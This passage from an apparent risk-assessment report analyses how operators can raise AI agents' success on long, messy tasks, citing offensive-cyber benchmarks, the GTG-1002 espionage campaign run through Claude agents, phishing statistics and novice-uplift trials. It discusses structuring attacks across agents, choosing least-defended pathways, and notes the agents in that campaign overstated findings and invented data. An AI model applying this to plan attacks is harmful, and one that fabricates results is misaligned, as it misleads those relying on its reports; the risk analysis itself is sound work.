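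Operators may also not know which facts are missing. In tests by Trinh and colleagues on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had to work from the instructions. A person who writes a briefing before the work begins has a similar problem, because many of the gaps have not yet been discovered. An expert might anticipate more of them. Trials with novices and experts give some evidence on how much skill matters.

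It helps if the operator stays in touch with the agent and answers questions as they arise. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients had left many requirements out of their first request. Of the requirements that came up later, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest after that. An operator who briefs an agent once and leaves would miss these.

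Finally, an agent can misunderstand a correct answer. When Li and colleagues asked the agents about requirements that the client had fully explained during the conversation, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. If a job has five such requirements and the agent has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each, it has a 23% chance of getting at least one wrong. Smaller jobs have fewer requirements to misunderstand, which is one reason for an operator to divide the work.

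## Dividing the work and checking the pieces

An operator who gives a long job to AI agents in pieces has five things to do:

1. Divide the job into pieces short enough for an agent to do fairly reliably.
2. Assign each piece to an agent, along with the information it needs.
3. Check each result.
4. Send failed pieces back for another try.
5. Join the finished pieces into something that works.

Dividing a job among agents and checking the pieces affects the case for a messiness discount because each agent faces a shorter task and the checks provide the midway feedback that messy jobs often lack. Most of the benefit depends on the checks. Without them, dividing a job can make it less likely to succeed.

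### How good the checking has to be

Suppose an agent has a four-hour task horizon and a slope of 0.86, as in the earlier worked example, and a job would take a skilled person 32 hours. The logistic formula gives the agent a 14% chance of completing the whole job alone. If the operator divides it into 32 one-hour pieces, the agent has a 77% chance on each piece. But all 32 have to be right, which has about a 0.02% chance of happening.

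Now suppose that the operator checks every piece, catches a share c of the failures, never rejects good work, and retries each piece until it passes. If p is the agent's success rate on one piece, the probability that an accepted piece is correct is:

q = p / (p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The whole job succeeds with probability q³². The table also gives results for the case where the job and its pieces remain messy enough to justify a discount factor of 3, which cuts the four-hour horizon to 80 minutes.

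| How the operator runs the job | Success, clean work | Success, messy work |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent the whole job | 14% | 6% |
| Divides it, no checking | 0.02% | Almost zero |
| Catches 80% of failures | 15% | 1% |
| Catches 90% | 38% | 9% |
| Catches 95% | 62% | 29% |
| Catches 99% | 91% | 78% |
| Catches every failure, at most five tries per piece | 98% | 59% |

On clean work, an operator who catches 80% of failures does hardly better than one who hands over the whole job without checking it. To reach a 50% chance of success, the operator must catch about 93% of failures if the pieces are clean and 97% if they are messy. The difficulty is in recognising bad work. The amount of checking is modest, since a clean piece needs 1.3 tries on average and the whole job needs about 42 checks.

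If the operator can divide the job and catch 93% of failures, human help does more than cancel the discount. An agent with a four-hour horizon could then complete a 32-hour job half the time, so even its unadjusted horizon would be only an eighth of the job length it can manage with help.

These figures rest on the assumptions that pieces succeed or fail independently, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, that one-hour pieces are as hard as typical one-hour benchmark tasks, and that joining the pieces takes no extra work. The figure for unchecked division is probably too low, because an agent working on a whole job may repair some of its own mistakes, and the parts of a job may be similar enough to tend to succeed or fail together.

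How much dividing a task helps by itself depends on how the risk of failure changes during the task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute of human working time. If so, the chance of success for an agent with a four-hour horizon halves with every four hours of work. The agent has an 84% chance of completing a one-hour piece and a 0.4% chance of completing 32 hours of work, whether or not the operator divides it. If the risk of failure instead rises as an agent works, giving each piece to a fresh agent would help even without checks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide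 some evidence of a rising risk for several leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

### When the same piece keeps failing

The assumption that retries are independent is badly wrong, as GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results near its horizon suggested. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

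Zhao's model gives a way to estimate what this does to divided work. It treats each task as having a hidden difficulty that its length doesn't reveal. The chance that r attempts at the same task all succeed is then:

1 / (1 + (r^θ × t/h)^β)

A smaller θ means repeated attempts are more alike. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, Zhao's median estimate of θ in METR's newer data is about 0.52. With that value, all five attempts at a one-hour piece fail 13% of the time, compared with 0.07% if attempts are independent. About four of the 32 pieces would remain unfinished. In the best case for clean work, the chance of finishing the job would fall from 98% to about 1%.

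Zhao doesn't apply the model to divided work, and the estimate depends on all the model's assumptions. But even if the estimate is off by a large factor, someone has to deal with the stuck pieces by splitting them again, supplying a missing fact, trying a different AI model or doing them by hand. In the example, the operator may have to get about four hours of skilled work done, which an expert is much more likely to manage than a novice.

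### Letting AI check the pieces

An operator who can't judge the work might have the AI check it instead. In the best case, this works extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

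If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If the model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, requiring a three-vote margin reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. A million-move solution then has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. Without voting, it would almost certainly contain a mistake.

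The puzzle was unusually well suited to this approach. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and gave the model the winning strategy, so nobody had to work out how to divide the job. The model's errors were also mostly unrelated from one try to the next, which helped because voting only works if the right answer is the most common one.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that a different puzzle, swapping two rows of coloured pieces, does not meet that condition. They again gave models the strategy and had them make one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. Voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces on each side, but only from zero to 16% with 12.

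The hard moves differed between models, which suggests using one model to check another, but different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones under the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Agreement among ten AI reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

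Testing a piece in the real world avoids this problem. A program, for example, runs or crashes regardless of the models' predictions. An unskilled operator can most safely delegate the pieces that can be tested this way.

### Guided and unguided agents in security tests

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of dividing offensive cyber work. They took 40 professional-level puzzles from four capture-the-flag contests and wrote a series of intermediate questions for each. Eight models attempted every puzzle both unguided and guided. Unguided agents had the task description and up to 15 steps. Guided agents received the questions one at a time, with up to five steps and a single answer for each, and the last question asked for the puzzle's solution.

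Guidance raised the average success rate across the eight models only slightly, from 9.7% to 10.9%. GPT-4o improved from 12.5% to 17.5%, and the hardest puzzle it solved with guidance had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest it solved without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, but with only 40 puzzles and one attempt at each, that is a difference of one puzzle.

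The small gains roughly match the arithmetic, because the test divided the work but never returned a wrong answer for another attempt. OpenAI's o1-preview answered an average of 46.8% of the intermediate questions but solved only 10% of the puzzles. The questions also revealed information. In one run, GPT-4o failed to identify a file that contained a flaw, but the next question named the file, and GPT-4o then solved the puzzle. So the guided results combine the effect of dividing the work with the effect of giving the agent information.

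In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models three attempts and counted the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an interactive terminal, solved 20% of the puzzles unguided and 27.5% guided. The hardest puzzle solved with guidance had taken a human team just over two hours. No model solved the hardest puzzle in the set, which had taken people almost 25 hours, even when the questions pointed to the right technique.

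Those models are now old. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best unguided scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, although the later results come from subsets of the puzzles. Agents no longer need much help with these puzzles, so measuring the effect of guidance requires harder tasks.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real web applications and simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex agent program, completed 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with detailed ones. On tasks that began inside a network, detailed hints raised its completion rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. With a slope of 1, these gains amount to multiplying the agent's horizon by about 2.6 and 1.9.

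The hints included the location and type of the weaknesses, which an attacker would first have to find out. The gains therefore show how much it helps to have already finished that search. An operator who only suggests a sensible order of work should expect smaller gains.

Tests outside security also suggest that guidance helps when it settles a decision the agent would otherwise get wrong. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a test built around simulated office work, hints that simplified the planning raised GPT-4o's average score on some of the hardest tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated job of making lamps from bought parts. The agent averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without a hint and 9.2 with one. Without the hint, it rejected suitable stands as too expensive because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget.

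General advice on procedure can be useless. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of three agents that could each see or do only part of what a puzzle required. Even a playbook that named the roles and prescribed a procedure didn't improve success over no hint. Detailed advice can also make results worse. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), agents given the correct solution to a machine-learning research task did better when the challenge was to find an approach, but worse on several kinds of data-preparation task, where their own coding errors kept them from reproducing the solution.

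### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of attackers dividing work among AI agents is a 2025 espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

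The operators built software that used Claude to break each attack into separate technical tasks and assign them to Claude agents. The software also tracked progress and combined the results. The operators therefore did much of the dividing and combining once, when they built the software, and could reuse it against every target.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | Operators |
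| Mapping systems and looking for weaknesses | AI, almost without guidance |
| Moving from reconnaissance to an active attack | AI prepared it, operators approved it |
| Using stolen credentials to go further into a network | AI, once operators had authorised it |
| Sorting stolen data by intelligence value | AI |
| Deciding what data to take and keep | Operators |
| Keeping records for other operators | AI |

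Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving one to four hours of AI work. In another, they spent five to twenty minutes on two to six hours of AI work. The AI's hours are running time, so they can't be compared directly with a task horizon.

The AI made errors that the operators had to catch. It often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator can easily detect a bad credential by trying it, but needs knowledge of the subject to judge whether a document is secret or valuable.

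The campaign supports the claim that operators can keep the few decisions that need judgement and leave most of the labour to agents. It is weaker evidence of how much the operators' involvement improved their chances. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors the operators missed or how the same agents would have done alone, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. The group also had around 30 targets, so it could fail against most of them and still succeed overall.

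The case also doesn't show that novices could do the same. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale, but the group it caught was well resourced and professionally coordinated. Irregular says AI made a skilled team more effective and let it do more.

### Work that resists division

Dividing some tasks makes them harder. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on six benchmarks, using the same total computing budget for each. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinating agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Agents had to spend part of their budget telling each other what they had done, and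 they lost information in the process.

In the same experiments, teams amplified errors 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed their output, but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checked results before combining them. The coordinators were AI agents, and a capable human might do better. A human who understands the job can also avoid splitting up parts that belong together.

Pieces of a task can also be too small. In the puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé studied, an agent that saw only the current position could not recover from an earlier mistake. They got better results by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and by combining predictions made from neighbouring positions. With 12 puzzle pieces on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with voting alone to 56%. An operator therefore needs pieces of work that are short enough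 for the agent to do reliably but long enough for errors to show.

Joining the pieces is itself a task. Suppose a skilled person would need another four hours to do this in the 32-hour example. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at that half the time, so the chance of finishing the job falls from 98% to 49% even if the checking is perfect. The operator can retry the joining too, but only if someone can tell whether the assembled result works. When it doesn't, the fault may be in how the pieces interact, even though each one passed its own check. A chain of 32 pieces has 31 pairs of neighbours that must fit, but if every piece can affect every other, there are 496 pairs.

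Someone with an overall design can prevent many of these faults by deciding in advance what each piece must deliver to the others. Models were still poor at this in late 2025. Irregular found that they were good at individual technical steps but struggled to keep an accurate picture of the system they were attacking, or to change course when a route was blocked. They relied on people to set goals, coordinate the work and correct errors. Irregular cautioned that this weakness may not last.

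Better agents don't necessarily reduce the human's work in proportion. In a January 2026 note, METR says that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. METR expects this but gives no measurements. If 20 interventions of ten minutes each became 10 of 25 minutes, for example, the total would rise from 200 minutes to 250. METR also says that some tasks aren't worth handing to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failure has serious consequences and the results are hard to verify. An operator who can't check such work gains little from dividing it, and may do better with a plan whose steps are easier to check.

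## Choosing the least messy route to harm

Someone who wants to cause a particular harm needs only one plan that works. A benchmark average describes how well an agent does on a typical task, so it understates the danger if that person can find a plan that is unusually easy for the agent.

### What a free choice is worth

Suppose that five pathways of equal length lead to the same harm, and that an actor with an AI has a different chance of completing each one: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. An actor who picks a pathway at random succeeds 20% of the time on average, while one who knows the odds picks the best pathway and succeeds 50% of the time. With a slope of 1, that difference is equivalent to a fourfold increase in the agent's horizon. An assessor who based the messiness discount on the average pathway would therefore make it four times too large.

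The benefit comes entirely from the differences between pathways. If all five had a 20% chance, knowing the odds would be useless. Benchmark tasks of similar length do vary widely in difficulty. For example, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each of the five pathways had an independent one-in-three chance of being that easy, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, because a pathway usually contains many tasks that must all succeed, and pathways to the same harm often share steps.

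Assessors can also overestimate the benefit. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 20% on all five pathways and testers run it ten times on each. By luck alone, the highest of the five scores will average about 35%. To avoid this bias, testers should choose the best pathway from one set of runs and measure its success rate on another.

An AI acting alone could also pick an easy route to its goal. METR's messiness penalty doesn't account for this, because METR assigned every task. The selection effect therefore justifies a smaller discount for misuse than for autonomous AI only if people have more routes open to them or are better at judging routes. Money, accomplices and physical access give people more routes. Whether people judge them better probably depends on their expertise.

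### When choosing helps

An actor gains from choosing a pathway only if four conditions hold:

1. Several pathways to the harm exist.
2. Some are much less messy than others.
3. The actor can tell which is the least messy.
4. The least messy pathway still causes the harm that the threshold is about.

The table shows what happens to the 50% chance in the example when one of them fails.

| What goes wrong | Chance of success after choosing |
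|---|---|
| Defenders close the easiest pathway | 20% |
| Every pathway also needs a step that succeeds one time in ten | 5% |
| The actor identifies the best pathway only 60% of the time | 35% |
| The easiest pathway causes too little harm to count | 20% |

The 35% figure is based on the assumption that an actor who misses the best pathway picks at random from the other four, which average 12.5%. Novices are probably more likely to misjudge pathways because they don't know which steps practitioners find hard. They can ask the AI, but judging a plan in advance is itself a messy task, with no quick way to check the answer.

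An actor with poor information can make up for it by trying several pathways if each attempt takes few resources. Trying all five gives a 71% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent. If every pathway includes the step that succeeds one time in ten, the chance falls to about 10%, even if the actor tries that step afresh on each pathway.

Defenders gain most from closing a pathway when it is much easier than the rest. In the example, the actor loses 30 percentage points when the easiest pathway is closed, but only 5 more when the next one is closed. When several pathways are about equally easy, closing one achieves little.

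Whether an easy pathway causes enough harm to meet a threshold depends on what the threshold covers. Breaking into a small company wouldn't count towards a threshold for attacks on well-defended systems. But if the threshold covers total damage, easy pathways may matter most. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), for example, puts the average loss in internet crime complaints at $20,699 and the total at almost $21 billion.

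### Shared bottlenecks and the case of phishing

A step that every pathway needs is a shared bottleneck. In the example, the one-in-ten step cuts the chance of success to 2% for a random choice of pathway and 5% for the best choice, so an informed actor is still two and a half times as likely to succeed as one who chooses at random. If AI raised the chance of completing the shared step from 10% to 50%, the best pathway's chance would rise from 5% to 25%. If AI instead made everything else on that pathway certain to succeed, its chance would rise only to 10%, which is the most any pathway can reach while the shared step stays at 10%. A model can therefore be excellent at most of a pathway and add little to the danger if it doesn't help with the shared step.

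Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco made a similar point about cybercrime in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that assessors need to establish whether a model has an ability and also estimate how often criminals will use it and how much damage it will do. Criminals are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

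Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave three models 100 routine technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant, to show how test scores and risk can diverge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 answered just over half correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because this help sped up familiar techniques and still required technical knowledge. They expected more danger from automating the later stages of a ransomware attack, which would save much more labour. The models and their scores are now out of date, but a higher score wouldn't show how much the help matters to an attacker.

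The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI-written emails seemed to meet all four conditions for adoption. Yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, recorded a steady rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. After that, its counts were stable.

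Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing the emails probably did not limit the number of attacks. They acknowledged that criminals might be adopting AI slowly. They also cited Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes measures the wrong skill.

### What the 2026 figures add

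Later figures from the FBI, from APWG (2026) and from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* help to test this reading.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing complaints to the FBI | 298,878 in 2023; 193,407 in 2024 | 191,561 in 2025 |
| Losses in those complaints | $18.7 million in 2023; $70.0 million in 2024 | $215.8 million in 2025 |
| Attacks counted by APWG | 3.76 million in 2024 | 3.8 million in 2025 |
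| Attacks counted by the Cybercrime Information Center | 1.96 million in the year to April 2025 | 4.25 million in the year to April 2026 |

The FBI and APWG figures fit the view that AI has not greatly increased the number of attacks. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 1.07 million attacks from April to June, 10% more than in the previous quarter but 5% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. The Cybercrime Information Center's count more than doubled, but the number of reports it collected also nearly doubled, so wider collection may explain part of the rise.

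Losses have grown much faster than complaints. The average loss per phishing complaint to the FBI rose from $63 in 2023 to $1,127 in 2025. AI may have made attacks more effective without making them more common, but these figures can't establish that. Fewer than one in 200 of the 2025 phishing complaints mentioned AI, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used it. The FBI may also have changed how it collects or sorts complaints, since people aged 60 or over filed 1% of the phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025.

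Criminals seem to get more from AI in conversations than in mass emails. Complaints that mentioned AI involved $893 million in losses across all types of crime, and investment scams accounted for 71% of that. The FBI says these scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the victim. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes voice chatbots that screen potential victims in large numbers before human fraudsters take over. If finding gullible people took the most work in a scam, as Herley's argument implies, AI that screens victims could matter more than AI that writes better emails.

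Even if an AI writes perfect emails, other bottlenecks remain, and some are physical. According to Europol, most online fraud now relies on SIM farms, which are groups of devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. Criminals use them to send messages and open accounts without revealing who they are. In October 2025, police arrested seven people whose farm had at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards, and whose service had been used to create more than 49 million online accounts. Fraudsters also need somewhere to receive the money. APWG describes one email-fraud group that controls a vast network of bank accounts held by intermediaries.

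Lukošiūtė and Swanda were probably right that writing was not the main bottleneck in phishing. This does not show that AI has had little effect on fraud in general, because criminals can use AI for other steps.

### Opportunists and committed attackers

An attacker who will accept any victim benefits most from having a choice of targets. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each target, someone who tries 300 independent targets has a 95% chance of at least one success, while someone who needs to hit a particular target has a 1% chance, unless repeated attempts help. GTG-1002 had this advantage, with about 30 targets.

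Phishing data suggest that opportunists switch targets quickly. APWG reports, using data from its member Crane Authentication, that the telecoms sector's share of phishing fell from 33% to 4.2% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share aimed at webmail and online software rose from 20% to 29.1%. Crane's fraud specialist thought the scammers had most likely moved to other targets that offered webmail. Phishers also spread their attacks widely. APWG identified 941 targeted brands in the second quarter, and half of them faced five attacks or fewer.

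AI could increase the number of targets worth attacking. Irregular argues that a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion today, mainly because attackers with the necessary skill have more valuable targets. If AI makes the expensive steps of an intrusion cheap, such companies become worth attacking. This is a forecast of how attackers will respond to lower costs, based on models' performance in Irregular's own tests rather than on data about attacks.

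A committed attacker still has some choice, because one organisation may have many ways in. Irregular sees this as a general advantage for attackers, who can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. But different ways in can lead to the same internal network and security team, and when they do, choosing another entry point doesn't remove those later bottlenecks.

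Defenders can remove some of an opportunist's options, but the opportunist may switch to another. Europol describes phishing by email and text message as a direct response to Europe's adoption of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. According to Crane Authentication, phishing by text message rose 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

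Criminals also replace the services they lose. After police closed Archetyp Market, a large online drug market, in June 2025, a new market called BlackOps opened within weeks. It started with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Closures still do damage, since Europol found that markets were surviving for less time and that users trusted them less.

Closing something that many attacks depend on may have a longer-lasting effect. APWG counted 597,789 phishing attacks in April 2023, around the time of the Freenom closure. By June 2026, its monthly count had reached only 425,808, the highest since then. Other changes over those three years could also have kept the count down.

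### Chemical and biological harms

People seeking to cause harm probably have less useful choice among chemical and biological routes than among cyber routes, although the public evidence is thin. In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) argues that biological misuse depends on physical inputs that governments can regulate, such as specialised equipment and controlled materials. These controls could work even if models became more capable or their own safeguards failed. Ben_N thinks chemical harms are probably similar but claims little knowledge of them. Ben_N is also a self-described "relatively uninformed outsider", so the post is not expert evidence for the argument.

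If Ben_N is right, an actor would have fewer real options than a long list of theoretical pathways suggests. Pathways that look different on paper could share the same difficult physical steps, some of which stay messy whatever help the AI receives. The chance of completing those steps would then cap every pathway's chance of success, as in the example where the best pathway's chance falls from 50% to 5%.

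Learning which pathways work is also harder. In many cyberattacks, an attacker can see quickly whether a step worked and try another target if it didn't. Physical attempts generally cost more and take longer, so an actor can test fewer pathways. Thresholds in these fields also often concern mass casualties, which rules out easy pathways that could cause only limited harm.

The size of this difference depends on how well the controls work. A regulated input stops being a shared bottleneck if an actor can get it somewhere with weaker rules. For example, Europol found that criminals' associates buy SIM cards in bulk in countries with little or no registration, then carry them to the farms. Ben_N points out that authorities have time to intervene in a process that takes weeks and needs visible inputs, but that controls on inputs could fail if technology eventually made the whole process cheap,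 local, fast and hard to detect.

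## What happens when novices and experts work with AI

The argument for a smaller discount assumes that a person and an AI together do better on messy work than the AI does alone. Few studies of people using AI also test the AI by itself. In those that do, novices using the AI often score lower than the AI alone, and the clearest improvement comes from an expert who steps in only when the AI gets stuck.

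### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the non-profit research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices, and others had technical skills but were not expert attackers. Half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked questions covering an attack from start to finish. The tasks involved network operations, operating systems and finding software flaws.

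Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

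A trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. Suppose the participants were split evenly between two skill levels, everyone tried the easiest chain, and 20% of novices finished it without AI. An 18-point gain would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no effect and nearly three times as many novices finishing. The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift, because a trial can't detect a difference between two groups that both almost always fail.

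The novices' gains came mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but didn't help them equally with every later step. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone using a model without safeguards might therefore have gained more.

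The trial gives little support to the view that AI made novices dangerous in 2025. It compared people with AI to people without AI, so it gives no direct evidence about the discount.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND then repeated the challenges with AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The study used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and model fees totaled less than $20. In the earlier trial, people with a chatbot and up to eight hours had almost never solved the harder challenges.

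Sperisen and colleagues gave the agents simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and supervised them only lightly, mainly stepping in when a process stopped responding. From this, they conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They did not test this on novices, who might be slower to notice a stalled process, but the inference is reasonable because the instructions required so little expertise.

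One result may have been easier to achieve than it looks. The researchers saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. In real systems, an agent might likewise exploit what an earlier intruder left behind if the owners had not fully repaired the damage.

### Newer models, agents or less human involvement

The re-test used newer models, gave them direct control of a computer and involved people less. RAND changed all three at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

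Newer models probably explain only part of the improvement. About six months separate the models of August 2025 from Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported Lyptus's estimate that offensive cyber horizons double every 5.7 months, so the horizon should have roughly doubled. With a slope of 1, a doubling would raise a 5% success rate to about 10%, or a 50% rate to 67%. It would not turn almost certain failure into success on every challenge. But the trend is an average, and a particular model can be well above it.

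Whatever model they use, agents have an advantage because they can run a command, read the result and try something else without waiting for a person to copy text back and forth. They can therefore use much more computation in the same time. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance on simulated attacks by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. The tests covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

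A university hacking competition gives better evidence because people and agents used the same models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Participants had a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran four agent programs on the same challenges and models without human help.

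The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and would have finished second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95 in model fees. The result can't be due to a newer model, since participants could choose the same model that the agent used.

The agents' results depended heavily on their software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 challenges in the weakest agent program and 12 in the strongest. The stronger programs let the model install tools and run commands freely, while the weaker ones restricted it to a fixed set. Agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge. Better tools and repeated attempts could therefore explain some of the agents' lead over human teams, even if the people using the assistant had made good decisions.

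Judging by the conversation logs, the participants also seem to have limited their teams' performance. They typically ran the assistant's suggested commands and reported the results within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many passed messages between the model and the computer without assessing the model's proposals. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor instructions and missing context often held teams back more than the models' reasoning did. But a weak model still limited performance, and no agent using Claude Haiku 3.5 solved more than 3 challenges.

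### An expert who steps in when the agent is stuck

Tang and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that human help can improve an agent's performance. They asked the developers of the best agent to return to the five challenges it had failed and help it where necessary. The agent solved two more, which would have put it in first place.

In one of the two cases, the agent had to analyse a program that opened a window, but its computer had no display. It used up its budget trying to make the program run. Someone experienced in this kind of analysis told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code, while the agent did the rest of the work.

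The person supplied something the agent couldn't get and recognised that the agent was on the wrong track. The argument for a smaller discount relies on these kinds of help. The agent's success rate rose from 71% to 82%. With a slope of 1, that is equivalent to nearly doubling its horizon.

That estimate is probably too high for most operators. The helpers had built the agent, knew which challenges it had failed and could see where it had gone wrong. They also gave it another attempt, in which it might have solved one of the challenges without help. Two additional solutions are also too few for a reliable estimate.

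### Novices on biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026, a different group from the Cybench researchers), is a larger comparison of people alone, people with AI and AI alone. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked on longer computer tasks, each either with AI or without it.

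AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

The uplift is large, but AI alone often did better than novices with AI. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the eight benchmarks.

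| Benchmark | Novices with AI | AI alone | Novices' score as a share of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 51% |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | 70% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 132% |

On the molecular biology test, novices scored about half as high as AI did without them. On the pathogen test, novices scored almost four times as high with AI as without it, but about the same as the average model alone.

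Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, is the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that iterating with the models may have helped there. But a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early. The novices could also search the internet and compare several models, while each model alone had only one attempt at each question. Either difference could explain the gap.

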